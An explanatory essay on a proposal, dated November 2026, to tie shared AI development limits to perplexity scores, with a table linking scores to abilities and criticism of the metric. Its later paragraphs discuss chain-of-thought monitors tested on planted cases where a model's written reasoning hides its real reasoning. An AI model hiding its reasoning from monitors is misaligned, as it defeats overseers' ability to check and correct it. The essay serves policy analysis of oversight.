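On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The figure OpenAI tracks is its logarithm,

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token is e^(−L), averaged by multiplication. The essay links certain scores to abilities.

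| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

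The probabilities change slowly while the abilities change a lot. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers can therefore learn from perplexity that something new is likely, but not what to test for.

A shared limit based on this warning would treat missing evidence as a reason to stop. It would also address competition, because a company that stopped could expect its rivals to stop too. In the invented game, an agreement that both companies kept would give each a payoff of 3 however small x was, which an escalation rule or a better test inside one company can't do.

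Perplexity is a poor measure of danger, however, and could itself become mistaken evidence of safety. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that reasoning in steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models, and anyone who assumed that models within the limit were safe would have been misled.

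Companies also measure perplexity on different data. Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An independent body could reduce this problem by scoring every model on the same private text and adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A company could still make a model more dangerous through reinforcement learning without changing its score, so a workable limit would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities.

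The condition for going past the limit matters even more. Pachocki's example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that his proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A concrete version might require a new monitor to catch 100 out of 100 planted cases in which the model's written reasoning hides its real reasoning. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the monitor could still miss about 3% of such cases, and more if real cases are subtler than the planted ones.

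If each company judged for itself whether it had met the milestone, its rivals would have to trust results they couldn't see, as legislators had to in the summer of 2026. A company that suspected cheating would then have a reason to cheat first. Outside verifiers would need access to unreleased models and to the tests. OpenAI already gives its assessors some of this access, but every company in the agreement would have to do the same. The negotiators may not have long to agree on this, because OpenAI's perplexity curve accelerated steeply in 2026 and Pachocki thinks a burst of further advances could begin in 2027. He set no date and no first limit.
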